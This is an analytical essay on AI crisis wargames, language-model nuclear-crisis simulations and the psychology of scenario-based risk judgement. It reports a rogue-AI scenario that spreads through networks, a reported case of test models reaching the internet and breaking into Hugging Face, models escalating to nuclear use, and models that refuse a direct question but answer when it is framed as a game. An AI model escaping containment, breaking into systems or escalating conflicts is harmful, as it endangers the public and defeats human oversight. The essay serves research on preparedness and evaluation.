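Notetakers recorded the discussion, including plans and capabilities that participants never asked for but implied would be useful. RAND analysts then reviewed the notes for common themes, so some of what "participants wanted" is the analysts' inference. The write-up also counts sessions rather than people and doesn't identify the sessions, so readers can't tell whether the officials and analysts among the participants wanted different things.

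### Whom to blame

Participants' recommendations depended on who they thought had attacked. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so people in every session called for better ways to trace such attacks.

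The designers left the attacker's identity out of the first briefing, so participants were bound to ask about it. The conflict between the responses is the more useful finding because anyone can check it without playing.

Participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses, but that is true only once an attack is under way, because a government might regret cutting off a data centre over a false alarm.

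By the second turn, some participants doubted that any effective response was possible. They considered counterattacks ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. One group noticed that the AI would probably have compromised the telecommunications the government needed to organise its response. Schelling thought games could bring up overlooked problems like this one, which would arise with any AI that had spread so widely.

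The two groups that discussed the public could not agree on what civilians should do. Some participants wanted them to help, perhaps by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others thought vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

The sessions produced a long list of things to have ready before a crisis, including a private channel to Beijing, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a way to shut down particular robots without shutting down all of them. Smith and colleagues describe no budget that would have forced participants to choose among these, so the list doesn't show what they would give up to have them ready.

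### Disagreements that participants brought with them

In another scenario, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has already reached AGI and asks the US government for support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which participants split over whether to race. Those who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

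The two briefings could not settle whether AGI threatens everyone, since participants on both sides had heard the same facts. The session did show that their disagreement rested on this question. That helps, because two officials who argue about export controls may not realise that this is where they disagree. It also means that a count of votes for racing would mostly reflect whom RAND had invited.

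*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published set of sessions, ten exercises on biology with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. Participants disagreed about whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them altogether, and about whether to restrict AI models or go after the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better surveillance for new diseases, which a country could want whatever its view on AI, since natural pandemics happen too.

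### Three European cabinets

RAND's European branch used the method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each country. At each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet.

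Their government had publicly backed and funded the developer of FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model that criminals were now using for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download it and run it on their own machines. This tested the solutions from the first turn, because government pressure on FlowGPT's developer would no longer keep the capability away from criminals.

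Shamir and colleagues say that six issues dominated the discussions, though their summary lists seven:

- when a wave of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis
- how to act against a company the state has backed, which means admitting a failure and paying for it politically and economically
- how to manage a model's risks when only its developer can assess them
- how to prevent misuse of an open-weight model
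- how to protect critical infrastructure
- how to use the crisis to win lasting reforms
- whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or also with potential adversaries

The first issue delayed the officials, who had no agreed threshold for a national crisis and so debated what they were facing instead of responding to it. They did this even though the exercise's organisers had invited them to handle a crisis. Officials who had to notice a real one among ordinary cyberattacks would probably take longer.

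The officials also found that they depended on whatever FlowGPT's developer chose to tell them. They wanted their own experts to evaluate AI models, and they saw public funding and government contracts as a way to demand more information. Even a ministry that doesn't believe in the scenario can check what its existing contracts require AI companies to disclose.

The finding that international negotiations were too slow needs more caution. As in Intelligence Rising, the designers set the clock.

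### No opponent and no dice

In Intelligence Rising, teams compete and dice determine much of what happens. RAND writes the second briefing for its exercise in advance, so nothing participants recommend in the first turn can stop the AI from spreading. This removes most adjudication and therefore the risk that a facilitator will steer the outcome. It also makes sessions easier to compare, although RAND made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario between runs.

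The drawback of these exercises is that participants never learn whether their plan would have worked. They also face no opponent, which Schelling's case for games relied on, so only colleagues or the designers can surprise them.

*Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of two congressional committees defended American transport networks against an AI agent during a crisis over Taiwan. The agent had been trained on Chinese doctrine and past cyber operations. Each side distributed tokens across ten targets and won a target by placing three more tokens on it than the other side. The members spread their defences widely, while the agent concentrated on ports and later moved to logistics software that the members had left exposed.

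An opponent like this exploits gaps in a plan, but part of the lesson came from the scoring. Suppose each side has 20 tokens and the defender puts two on every target. An attacker who can see this puts five tokens on each of four targets and wins all four. Any competent attacker would do the same, even one that knew nothing about China.

RAND's format drops this contest to focus on what officials would do, and could do, if the crisis happened. Girven says, "The goal is not prediction but preparedness." The format can't show how likely the crisis is. All four Robot Insurgency sessions contained a rogue AI because RAND put one there, and they would have gone the same way whether the real chance was one in ten or one in a million.

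Deciding which preparations are worth funding still requires an estimate of how likely a crisis is. Suppose a backup system costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage in a crisis. It is worth buying if the chance of that crisis is above 2 percent. An exercise might reveal that no agency has the authority to switch to the backup in time, so it would prevent only $20 billion of damage. The chance would then have to be above 5 percent. The exercise improves the estimate of how much damage the backup would prevent, but it doesn't help determine whether the chance of a crisis is 1 percent or 10 percent. Actual incidents are better evidence for that. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face.

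### Rehearsals inside AI companies

AI companies have joined government exercises since at least June 2024. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes a four-hour session at Microsoft's offices in Virginia with more than 50 experts from governments and companies. The organisers did not disclose what incident they simulated.

The companies also rehearse on their own. In October 2026, the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow an AI catastrophe. The executives expected the catastrophe to be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water, and they expected the public and politicians to turn on them. Their planners assumed that Democrats would try to shut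 AI down quickly, but that this would be difficult because the economy depended on AI construction and open-weight models were already in circulation. The European officials also ran into the problem of open-weight models.

OpenAI confirmed only that it runs "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Later the same day, *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) described "Pentagon-style war games". Curi had mentioned the Pentagon's games only as a comparison, and did not give the rules, the results or the number of sessions. The two articles should not count as two independent reports.

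Curi found that the planning is mainly about educating members of Congress. The companies know regulation can't pass now, but they want to influence the laws politicians pass after a disaster. Rehearsing could help a company contain the damage faster, or only help it protect itself faster. If a company has practised briefing officials but the officials haven't practised questioning it, they will depend even more on what it chooses to tell them.

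Many insiders told Curi that they expect a major event within six to 12 months. This forecast needs its own evidence, because a company's decision to rehearse for a disaster doesn't prove that one is coming.

### Violet teaming

*Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, November 2026) describes a workshop on AI for disease surveillance that tried to combine an attacker's view with an official's. In security work, a red team looks for ways to attack a system and a blue team looks for ways to defend it. Violet teaming adds the people and institutions that will use the system. Batalis, Connors and colleagues believe the workshop was the first attempt to put the idea into practice.

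Experts worked in groups of four or five, each meant to include people who knew the technology, the field, government programmes and security. In the first of three sessions of about an hour, they advised the US Department of Defense on which AI capabilities would most improve a system that monitors samples for any kind of pathogen. In the second, they played terrorists deciding whether those capabilities would help them. In the third, they played officials who had to deploy the capabilities despite the weaknesses they had just found.

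Participants in the terrorists' session found that the particular AI biology tools they considered would only complicate an attack, contrary to the common fear that such tools will help people design worse diseases. They saw more use in corrupting the system's data to create false alarms that would hide a real attack. One group's defence against faked results was to check them by telephoning the laboratory.

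In the third session, policy experts pointed out that one promising proposal required legal powers that the agency in the scenario lacked, and the group changed the proposal. Exercises are useful for finding missing legal authority, because a technical discussion can easily overlook it and it is simple to verify afterwards.

Batalis and colleagues say their lessons on design are not a systematic evaluation of such methods. They had no comparison group, and the same experts might have thought of the telephone call in an ordinary meeting. Participants also attacked ideas from their own workshop, so they already knew what each idea was supposed to do. Giving each group's proposal to a different group would have come closer to Schelling's test of showing the drawing to someone else.

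### What changed afterwards

Smith and colleagues do not report measuring participants' beliefs before and after the sessions, and RAND's summaries of its other exercises do not mention doing so. At the end of each session, the facilitator asks participants to reconsider their first recommendations, but the Robot Insurgency write-up does not report how many changed their minds. These accounts also do not attribute any change in a law, budget or government procedure to a session.

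The exercises have informed further advice. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) used five of them, along with interviews and published research, to suggest what businesses and civil society could do. For example, insurers and large customers could demand safety measures from AI developers. Because the paper combines three kinds of evidence, it is hard to know what the exercises contributed. The Canadian government's Privy Council Office and the think tank CIGI co-hosted a full-day exercise in 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urged governments to act immediately, although it described its findings as preliminary.

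The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one participant who said, after a simulated loss of control at an AI company, that there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events. A game can't confirm that remark, so someone would have to ask the agencies what plans they have. Asking again a year later would show whether anything had changed.

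RAND plans to run Robot Insurgency again with some of the missing capabilities supplied, so that participants might be able to trace the attack quickly. This would test whether the ability they asked for in every session helps. Tracing the attack may not be enough, because in the original runs the second briefing told participants exactly who the attacker was, and many still thought the country lacked the means to respond.

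## Crisis games played by language models

RAND's plan to rerun Robot Insurgency with one thing changed is the right kind of experiment, but exercises are rarely rerun this way. Testing whether a rule caused a result requires playing the game many times with the rule and many times without it, and players such as former deputy secretaries are hard to schedule even once. Language models are always available, and League and Dawson (2026) point out in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that they can play hundreds of games in hours, while human teams manage dozens over months.

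*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests nine models in a tightly controlled crisis game. Each model advises the same fictional country, the only one with nuclear weapons, in a dispute over a resource called oranium. It picks a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch, and only the language of the prompt varies. Several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Models may therefore act differently in a game than they would for someone who asked in earnest.

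### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Newer models have since replaced all three.

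In each turn, both players go through the same steps without seeing the other's choice:

1. They assess the situation and the opponent.
2. They forecast the opponent's next action.
3. They choose a public signal and a private action, which need not match.

Players choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each turn, there is a small chance that an accident replaces a player's action with a more aggressive one. Only that player knows it was an accident.

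The table shows how far each model went, as a percentage of its games.

| | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86 | 79 | 64 |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike, or went further | 64 | 29 | 36 |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0 | 7 | 14 |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule raised an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

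People often quote a figure of 95 percent from this study, and League and Dawson give it as the rate of tactical nuclear use. In Payne's main results, 95 percent is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which can be as mild as putting forces on alert. (The share of games in which at least one side used a weapon could also be that high, since one player is enough.)

Behaviour differed greatly between games with and without a deadline. Without one, GPT-5.2 lost to the other models every time and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of cases. When there was a deadline, it won six out of eight games against the others and used tactical nuclear weapons every time. Claude won six out of six games without a deadline but two out of six with one. Payne concludes that a model which seems restrained under one framing may be dangerous under another, so anyone testing a model's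 safety should vary the time pressure.

That advice is sensible, but the experiment does not show that the deadline was the cause. Payne used different scenarios for the games with and without deadlines, and he acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. For example, a leader whose regime is about to fall has reasons to gamble even without a deadline.

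The prompts also supplied some of the reasoning that Payne attributes to the models. In every game about a rising power and a declining one, the models argued that the opportunity might not come again. Payne counts this as support for the theory that states act before an opportunity passes. But when Claude explained one of its moves, it noted that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". Payne also compares Gemini's talk of exploiting its reputation for unpredictability with Nixon's "madman theory", but the briefing had described one of the two leaders as unpredictable.

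He also concludes that conflict speeds up when both sides find each other credible. Claude's game against itself, with high credibility on both sides, turned nuclear on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But GPT-5.2's game against itself had equally high credibility and lasted all 40 turns. With one game of each, the difference may have more to do with the models than with credibility.

### The model, the prompt or the game

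League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected similar escalation in their own game. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, face a crisis over a long-disputed border. The models write their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, and at first they also set their own goals.

In the first version, the two sides staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

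League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game sets rather than from the models' dispositions. They are cautious because they ran each version only a few times and their game differed from Payne's in two ways at once. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie instead trace the escalation to the models' training text, which contains far more writing about coercion and deterrence than about backing down.

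Payne's own results give League and Dawson some support. GPT-5.2 had the same menu of actions in all its games, but its use of nuclear weapons went from rare to universal when the scenarios changed. The game can't be the whole explanation, though, because Claude escalated much more than GPT-5.2 did in the games without deadlines. And if an explicit goal makes models escalate, that is hardly reassuring, because a government that asks an AI for advice in a crisis will usually state its goals.

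League and Dawson propose three studies, starting with the cheapest:

- **Where escalation comes from.** Take one fixed version of one model and one scenario, and vary only whether moves are free or from a menu, and whether the game sets the goals or the players do. They think a few hundred runs would be enough.
- **When models recite.** Start from a historical crisis and change it step by step to see when a model stops repeating what happened. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the state of the war.
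- **Whether the results generalise.** Repeat both studies on many models.

The first study has to cover all four combinations of games with and without a menu and with and without a set goal. Suppose the model used nuclear weapons in 80 percent of games that had both and in 10 percent of the other games. Removing either the menu or the goal would then prevent most of the escalation, and a researcher who tested removing only one would wrongly conclude that the other didn't matter.

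Repetition alone can't answer the question, because it makes a result more precise without removing bias. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

### Same moves, different referee

Language models have also started to adjudicate games that people play. According to War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, a few seminars at the college used language models to speed up adjudication of student exercises, with "universally positive" results. However, a positive reception doesn't show whether another referee would have ruled the same way.

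To test this, Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, took 378 actions from nine scripted games about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In these games, a player states the chance that an action will work, the adjudicator turns that into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die determines whether it does. Epstein kept the actions and dice rolls the same and changed only who set the target, or how.

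Under the rulebook, a player who claims a 60 percent chance of success gets a target of (100 − 60)/5 + 1, or 9. In one case the die showed 10, 2 was added under the rules, and the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used its own judgement to set the target at 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the same action failed on the same roll.

The table gives the percentage of outcomes that changed under each method. The single judges were Gemini and Anthropic's Opus 5.

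| Who sets the target | Changed from the rulebook's outcome | Changed when the same judge ruled again |
|---|---|---|
| A judge adjusting the rulebook's number | about 5 | 3 to 6 |
| A judge deciding alone | 10 to 12 | 14 to 16 |
| The median of four judges | about 11 | not measured |

When a model judged outcomes alone, two runs differed from each other more often than a run differed from the rulebook. This can happen because the rulebook's results never vary, while both runs do. Switching to the other company's model changed only about 3 percentage points more outcomes than rerunning the same model, and nine games are too few to confirm even that difference. How much freedom the judge had therefore affected consistency more than which model was judging.

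The panel of four changed 40 outcomes, 24 from failure to success and 16 from success to failure. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the number of successes rose by only 8, from 271 to 279. Someone checking whether the panel was too generous overall would have found almost nothing wrong.

The changes also affected the exercise's published conclusions. Under the rulebook, a new generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work in six of the nine games, but under the panel this happened in all nine. That count depends on only 15 rulings, and it changed every time a judge ruled again. The conclusion that the players would adopt a condition on releasing future agents depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games under every adjudicator, though in one repeat it held in only eight.

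Epstein had written down four predictions before he saw any results:

- **The panel's targets would follow the players' claimed odds less closely than those of a single judge adjusting the rulebook.** This held. The panel's targets had almost no relation to the claims.
- **The panel would depend less on any one model.** He tested this only partly. Removing one of the four moved an action's chance of success by about 4 percentage points, while swapping a judge who ruled alone moved it by about 20. But removing one judge of four is a smaller change than replacing the only one.
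- **Wide disagreement within the panel would mark the rulings most likely to change.** This failed, with a correlation of 0.02.
- **Rulings would survive a player's objections.** He could not test this, since scripted players can't object.

The failed prediction matters in practice, because an organiser might reasonably have used the panel's disagreements to decide which rulings a person should check.

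Epstein measured how much the rulings varied but not whether they were right, and he had no human umpires to compare them with. He was also re-examining an exercise from his own organisation, the Long Game Project. A live player whose cyberattack failed in the first round would do something else in the second, but the script fixes every later move, so the study can't show how a whole game would have unfolded after a different ruling.

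### What a game without people can test

In War on the Rocks, Panda and Reddie argue that calling games between models wargames is a category error. They write that a wargame is a method for studying how people think under strategic conditions, and that games between models reveal little about a nuclear conflict that people control. There is evidence that models and people play differently. *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and according to Payne, the models were much more aggressive. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), on a NATO game with an AI opponent, found that the AI could behave too rationally, underrepresenting leaders' psychology and political volatility.

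League and Dawson accept that such games reveal more about models than about people. But they argue that models' behaviour is worth studying in its own right, because people and AI systems will increasingly make decisions together.

Like toy models, artificial games can also test theories in a limited way. One such theory is that the stronger side in a crisis prevails. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 had the larger nuclear force but lost every match against the other models, which had learned to predict that it would hold back. Whether or not GPT-5.2 resembles a president, this shows that superior force is not enough when opponents don't expect its owner to use it.

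Results that agree with a theory are weaker evidence, because the models may be repeating what they learned in training, as League and Dawson's France repeated the history of 1812. Payne finds support for Schelling's ideas about commitment, but the models had probably absorbed those ideas, along with decades of commentary on them.

Using such a game to advise a government requires much more. Matlin and his co-author Mark Riedl argue that no game of this kind should inform policy without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument, with evidence, that the game is fit for that use. Epstein proposes a statement that could be part of that case. It would give the adjudication method, the exact model, how many rulings change when the same judge repeats them, and how many rulings each conclusion depends on.

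The problem remains when humans play. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) cites earlier research by Emery, who found that computer assistance in wargames can make play more rational but also lead to more nuclear use. Goals, menus of options, deadlines, referees and facilitators can also affect what people do. A war in one exercise supports a conclusion about officials only if war still occurs when the rules that could have produced it are changed.

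Organisers can test part of this without bringing anyone back. If they record each action and dice roll, a second facilitator who hasn't seen the original rulings can adjudicate the game again. If the war that ended the game depended on one ruling, and the second facilitator rules differently, the organisers should not report that the players alone caused the war. Language models could also play hundreds of variants to find which rules seem to matter most, and the organisers could then vary those rules in the few sessions they can hold with people.

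## Experiments on how splitting, imagining and role-playing events alter judgement

League and Dawson propose changing one feature of a task given to language models, keeping the rest fixed and comparing the answers. Psychologists have long done the same with people. They have tested how splitting an event into parts, imagining it or acting it out affects people's estimates. These experiments dealt with car engines, floods, elections and strikes rather than AI risk, and most of the participants were students.

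### Causes left off the list

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a system's failure into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, a reprint of their 1978 study) used one for a car that won't start. It had seven main branches, including the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group did the same with a tree missing three branches.

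If the first group blames those three branches for 40 of the 100 failures, the second group should add 40 to "all other problems". The mechanics added too few, and instead blamed some of those failures on the branches they could see. Students made the same mistake.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for this. People may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. That trust would be more reasonable with a repair manual than with a list of the ways AI could go wrong.

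Dung pointed out that an incomplete list makes Carlsmith's estimate too low and the survival-stories estimate too high. The experiment with car mechanics suggests that adding a category for "anything else" won't fully correct this, because people assign it too little probability.

### Listing the ways something could happen

Adding items to a list also changes people's answers. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, *s*, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

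*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

If "late" has a support of 2 and "on time" has 8, people judge the chance that a flight will be late to be 20 percent. A question about a delay caused by bad weather, a missing crew, a mechanical fault or anything else describes the same event, but the list brings causes to mind, and the four parts may have a total support of 3. The judged chance then rises to 3/11, or 27 percent. Listing the ways a flight could arrive on time would lower it.

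Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed both effects, and other researchers have found the first in medicine. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, respondents judged the probabilities of several diagnoses for each of three patients. The probabilities should have added up to 100 percent but came to more, and the excess grew when the list named more diagnoses. The theory also has exceptions. It implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to 100 percent, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found both higher and lower totals in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

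*AI Survival Stories* describes four ways humanity might survive and argues that each is doubtful. If support theory is right, describing them separately could have the unintended effect of making survival seem more likely to readers who had thought of it only in general terms, unless the objections outweigh that effect.

The wording of a question can suggest a list of possibilities without stating it. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, and others for the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday, which is the same event. The first wording suggests two possibilities, so people who know nothing about the weather tend towards an answer of one half, while the second suggests seven and an answer of one in seven. The effect persisted when people had some information. After reading part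 of a recommendation letter, participants gave a job candidate a median chance of 40 percent under the first kind of wording and 23 percent under the second.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of these studies with 603 Americans. They mostly found the effect again, but it was weaker. They found no consistent support for the one study in which people chose between bets instead of stating probabilities, so wording may affect what people say more than what they do. An extreme version of these participants is the hypothetical reader with no opinions, who put the risk of AI catastrophe anywhere from 1.6 to 87.5 percent depending on how the questions were arranged.

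Listing an event's possible causes can also lower estimates of its likelihood if each cause comes with a small probability. Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor told people that they had a 58 percent chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Those who were also told how this divided among seven kinds of flea, at 7 to 10 percent each, judged infection less likely. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, replicated this with 200 people and asked them to explain their answers. Most people who saw the seven figures still answered close to 58 percent, but a minority gave very low answers, and some of these had averaged the figures instead of adding them. Participants who mentioned the 58 percent in their explanation showed no effect. This is a reason to print the total next to any published risk that is broken down by cause.

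### Why alternatives raise an estimate and steps can lower it

When forecasters split an event into required steps and multiply the probabilities, a habit of avoiding extreme numbers lowers their estimate, which is part of the multiple-stage fallacy. The same habit raises their estimate when they split the event into alternative routes, because they add the probabilities (if only one route can happen).

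Suppose there are six routes to a disaster and the right probability for each is 2 percent, for a total of 12 percent. A forecaster who feels overconfident writing 2 percent, and writes 5 percent for each instead, will get a total of 30 percent.

Adding required steps does not always lower an estimate, though, because people who read a chain of events as a story do not multiply the probabilities of the steps. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 245 students in April 1982 about events in the following year. Half judged the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half judged the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood, which can't be more likely, because it is only one way such a flood could happen. Yet the average estimate was 2.2 percent for a flood from any cause and 3.1 percent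 for a flood caused by the earthquake.

They then tested 115 professionals at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were analysts, and many used scenarios in their own work. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14 percent. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension at 0.47 percent, more than three times as high. For a similar pair of questions about oil, the estimates were 0.22 percent for a 30 percent fall in American consumption and 0.36 percent for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices.

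Tversky and Kahneman think that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. An invasion of Poland would make a break in relations quite likely, and thinking about this raises people's estimate of the chance that both will happen, even though the invasion is improbable. Another of their experiments supports this. In it, 58 percent of students said that a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. Only 29 percent made the mistake when the person over 55 was a different, unrelated man.

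Readers may therefore judge an outcome more likely when the steps required for it are told as a story, with each event causing the next, than when they hear only the outcome. If they instead assign a probability to each of the same steps and multiply, their estimate may be too low. *AI 2027* tells a story and Carlsmith asks for numbers, so the format could explain some of the difference in how readers react to them.

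That is a guess about AI that the Istanbul study did not test directly. Its participants judged either the bare outcome or the full story, and none judged the outcome on its own after reading the story. The probabilities were also tiny, so a threefold difference was only a third of a percentage point. The study does not imply that a good scenario would raise a 10 percent estimate to 30 percent. Tversky and Kahneman considered scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way to assign probabilities.

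### Imagining an election

Players in a tabletop exercise spend hours imagining a future, but the closest experiments are much shorter. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*. Students who had imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than students who had imagined Ford winning did.

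In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of its season record did not differ. In both experiments, Carroll also asked some students to explain the outcome they had imagined. This made no further difference, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on working out causes. He thought that imagining an event makes it easier to bring to mind, and that people take this ease as a sign that the event is likely.

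Carter won, so the students who had imagined his victory were closer to the truth. But they had learned nothing about the election, and being told to imagine a Ford victory would have moved them the other way. Players who came to expect faster AI progress during Intelligence Rising were right in much the same way.

In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues describe 1982 research by W. Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe when they had the chance. The cable television result is the best evidence in this section that imagining a future can change behaviour as well as stated beliefs.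 But the homeowners may have subscribed because imagining enjoying the service made them want it more, not because they thought they were more likely to have it.

Direct replications of Carroll's two experiments are hard to find, although Sherman and colleagues list several other studies with similar results. Research on imagining past events gives some idea of how reliable such effects are. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a systematic review, covers experiments in which people imagined childhood events they had initially thought unlikely to have happened. In 11 of 17 valid tests, imagining an event significantly raised people's belief that it had happened, but only a minority of participants changed their ratings.

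Sherman and his co-authors found that trying to imagine a disease could also make people think they were less likely to catch it, if the disease was hard to picture. Similarly, someone who tries and fails to picture how software might take over a country may conclude that it couldn't. A game that supplies the picture would remove that obstacle, but might then lead the player to overestimate the likelihood of a takeover.

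Levine worried in 1964 that spending hours in one scenario would make it seem probable. Carroll's results fit that worry, but both of the groups he compared had imagined something, so we can't tell how far either group moved from its initial judgement. The results do suggest a simple precaution for AI exercises: having players spend as long in a future that goes well as in one that goes badly.

### Predicting real conflicts

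Schelling thought that an opposing player would make moves an analyst could not foresee. If so, role-playing a conflict should predict its outcome better than thinking about it. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tested this with six real disputes, disguising details so that participants would not recognise the disputes.

Green gave each student in a group a role and a description of a real dispute, and the group negotiated until it reached a decision or ran out of time, typically within an hour. Other students read about the dispute and picked the most likely decision from a list. Green also wrote to 558 game theorists, 21 of whom sent forecasts. Role play matched the real decision 64 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the game theorists and 28 percent for the students who only read about the dispute.

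Critics suggested that the choice of disputes might have put the game theorists at a disadvantage. Green therefore added three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists had tried to predict in their own published work. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combined these with five of the original six disputes. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that matched what happened.

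| Conflict | Guessing | Students, reading only | Game theorists | Students, role-playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists against their government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
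| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role play beat the game theorists in all eight cases. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen about once in 256 tries. When Green and the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong (not the Armstrong of the AI race model) asked 77 academics, students and practitioners to guess the scores, the median guesses favoured the game theorists, with 50 percent for them and 40 percent for role play.

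In the sixth original dispute, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about a dangerous product. It was the only one in which the game theorists had won, by 84 percent to 76. Green left it out of the second study because only one side was present, so there was no interaction to simulate. This is a fair reason, but the omission also removed the game theorists' best result. Without it, their average in the first study falls from 37 to 28 percent.

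Eight disputes is a small sample, and Green chose ones for which information was easy to get. Most of the lists of possible decisions also date from after the disputes had ended. Someone who knows the outcome will make sure the list includes it, but a list written during a live crisis may omit what eventually happens. Most of the evidence comes from Green and Armstrong, and the second study reuses much of the first study's data, which includes Armstrong's earlier experiments.

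The student players predicted well despite their inexperience, so using them is less of a problem than it seems. In the steel dispute, Green gave the leading roles in eight groups to "natural leaders" and people good with numbers. Five of these groups got the answer right, as did five of the nine groups with random roles. Experience also made little difference among people who only read about the disputes. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices and found the experts little better.

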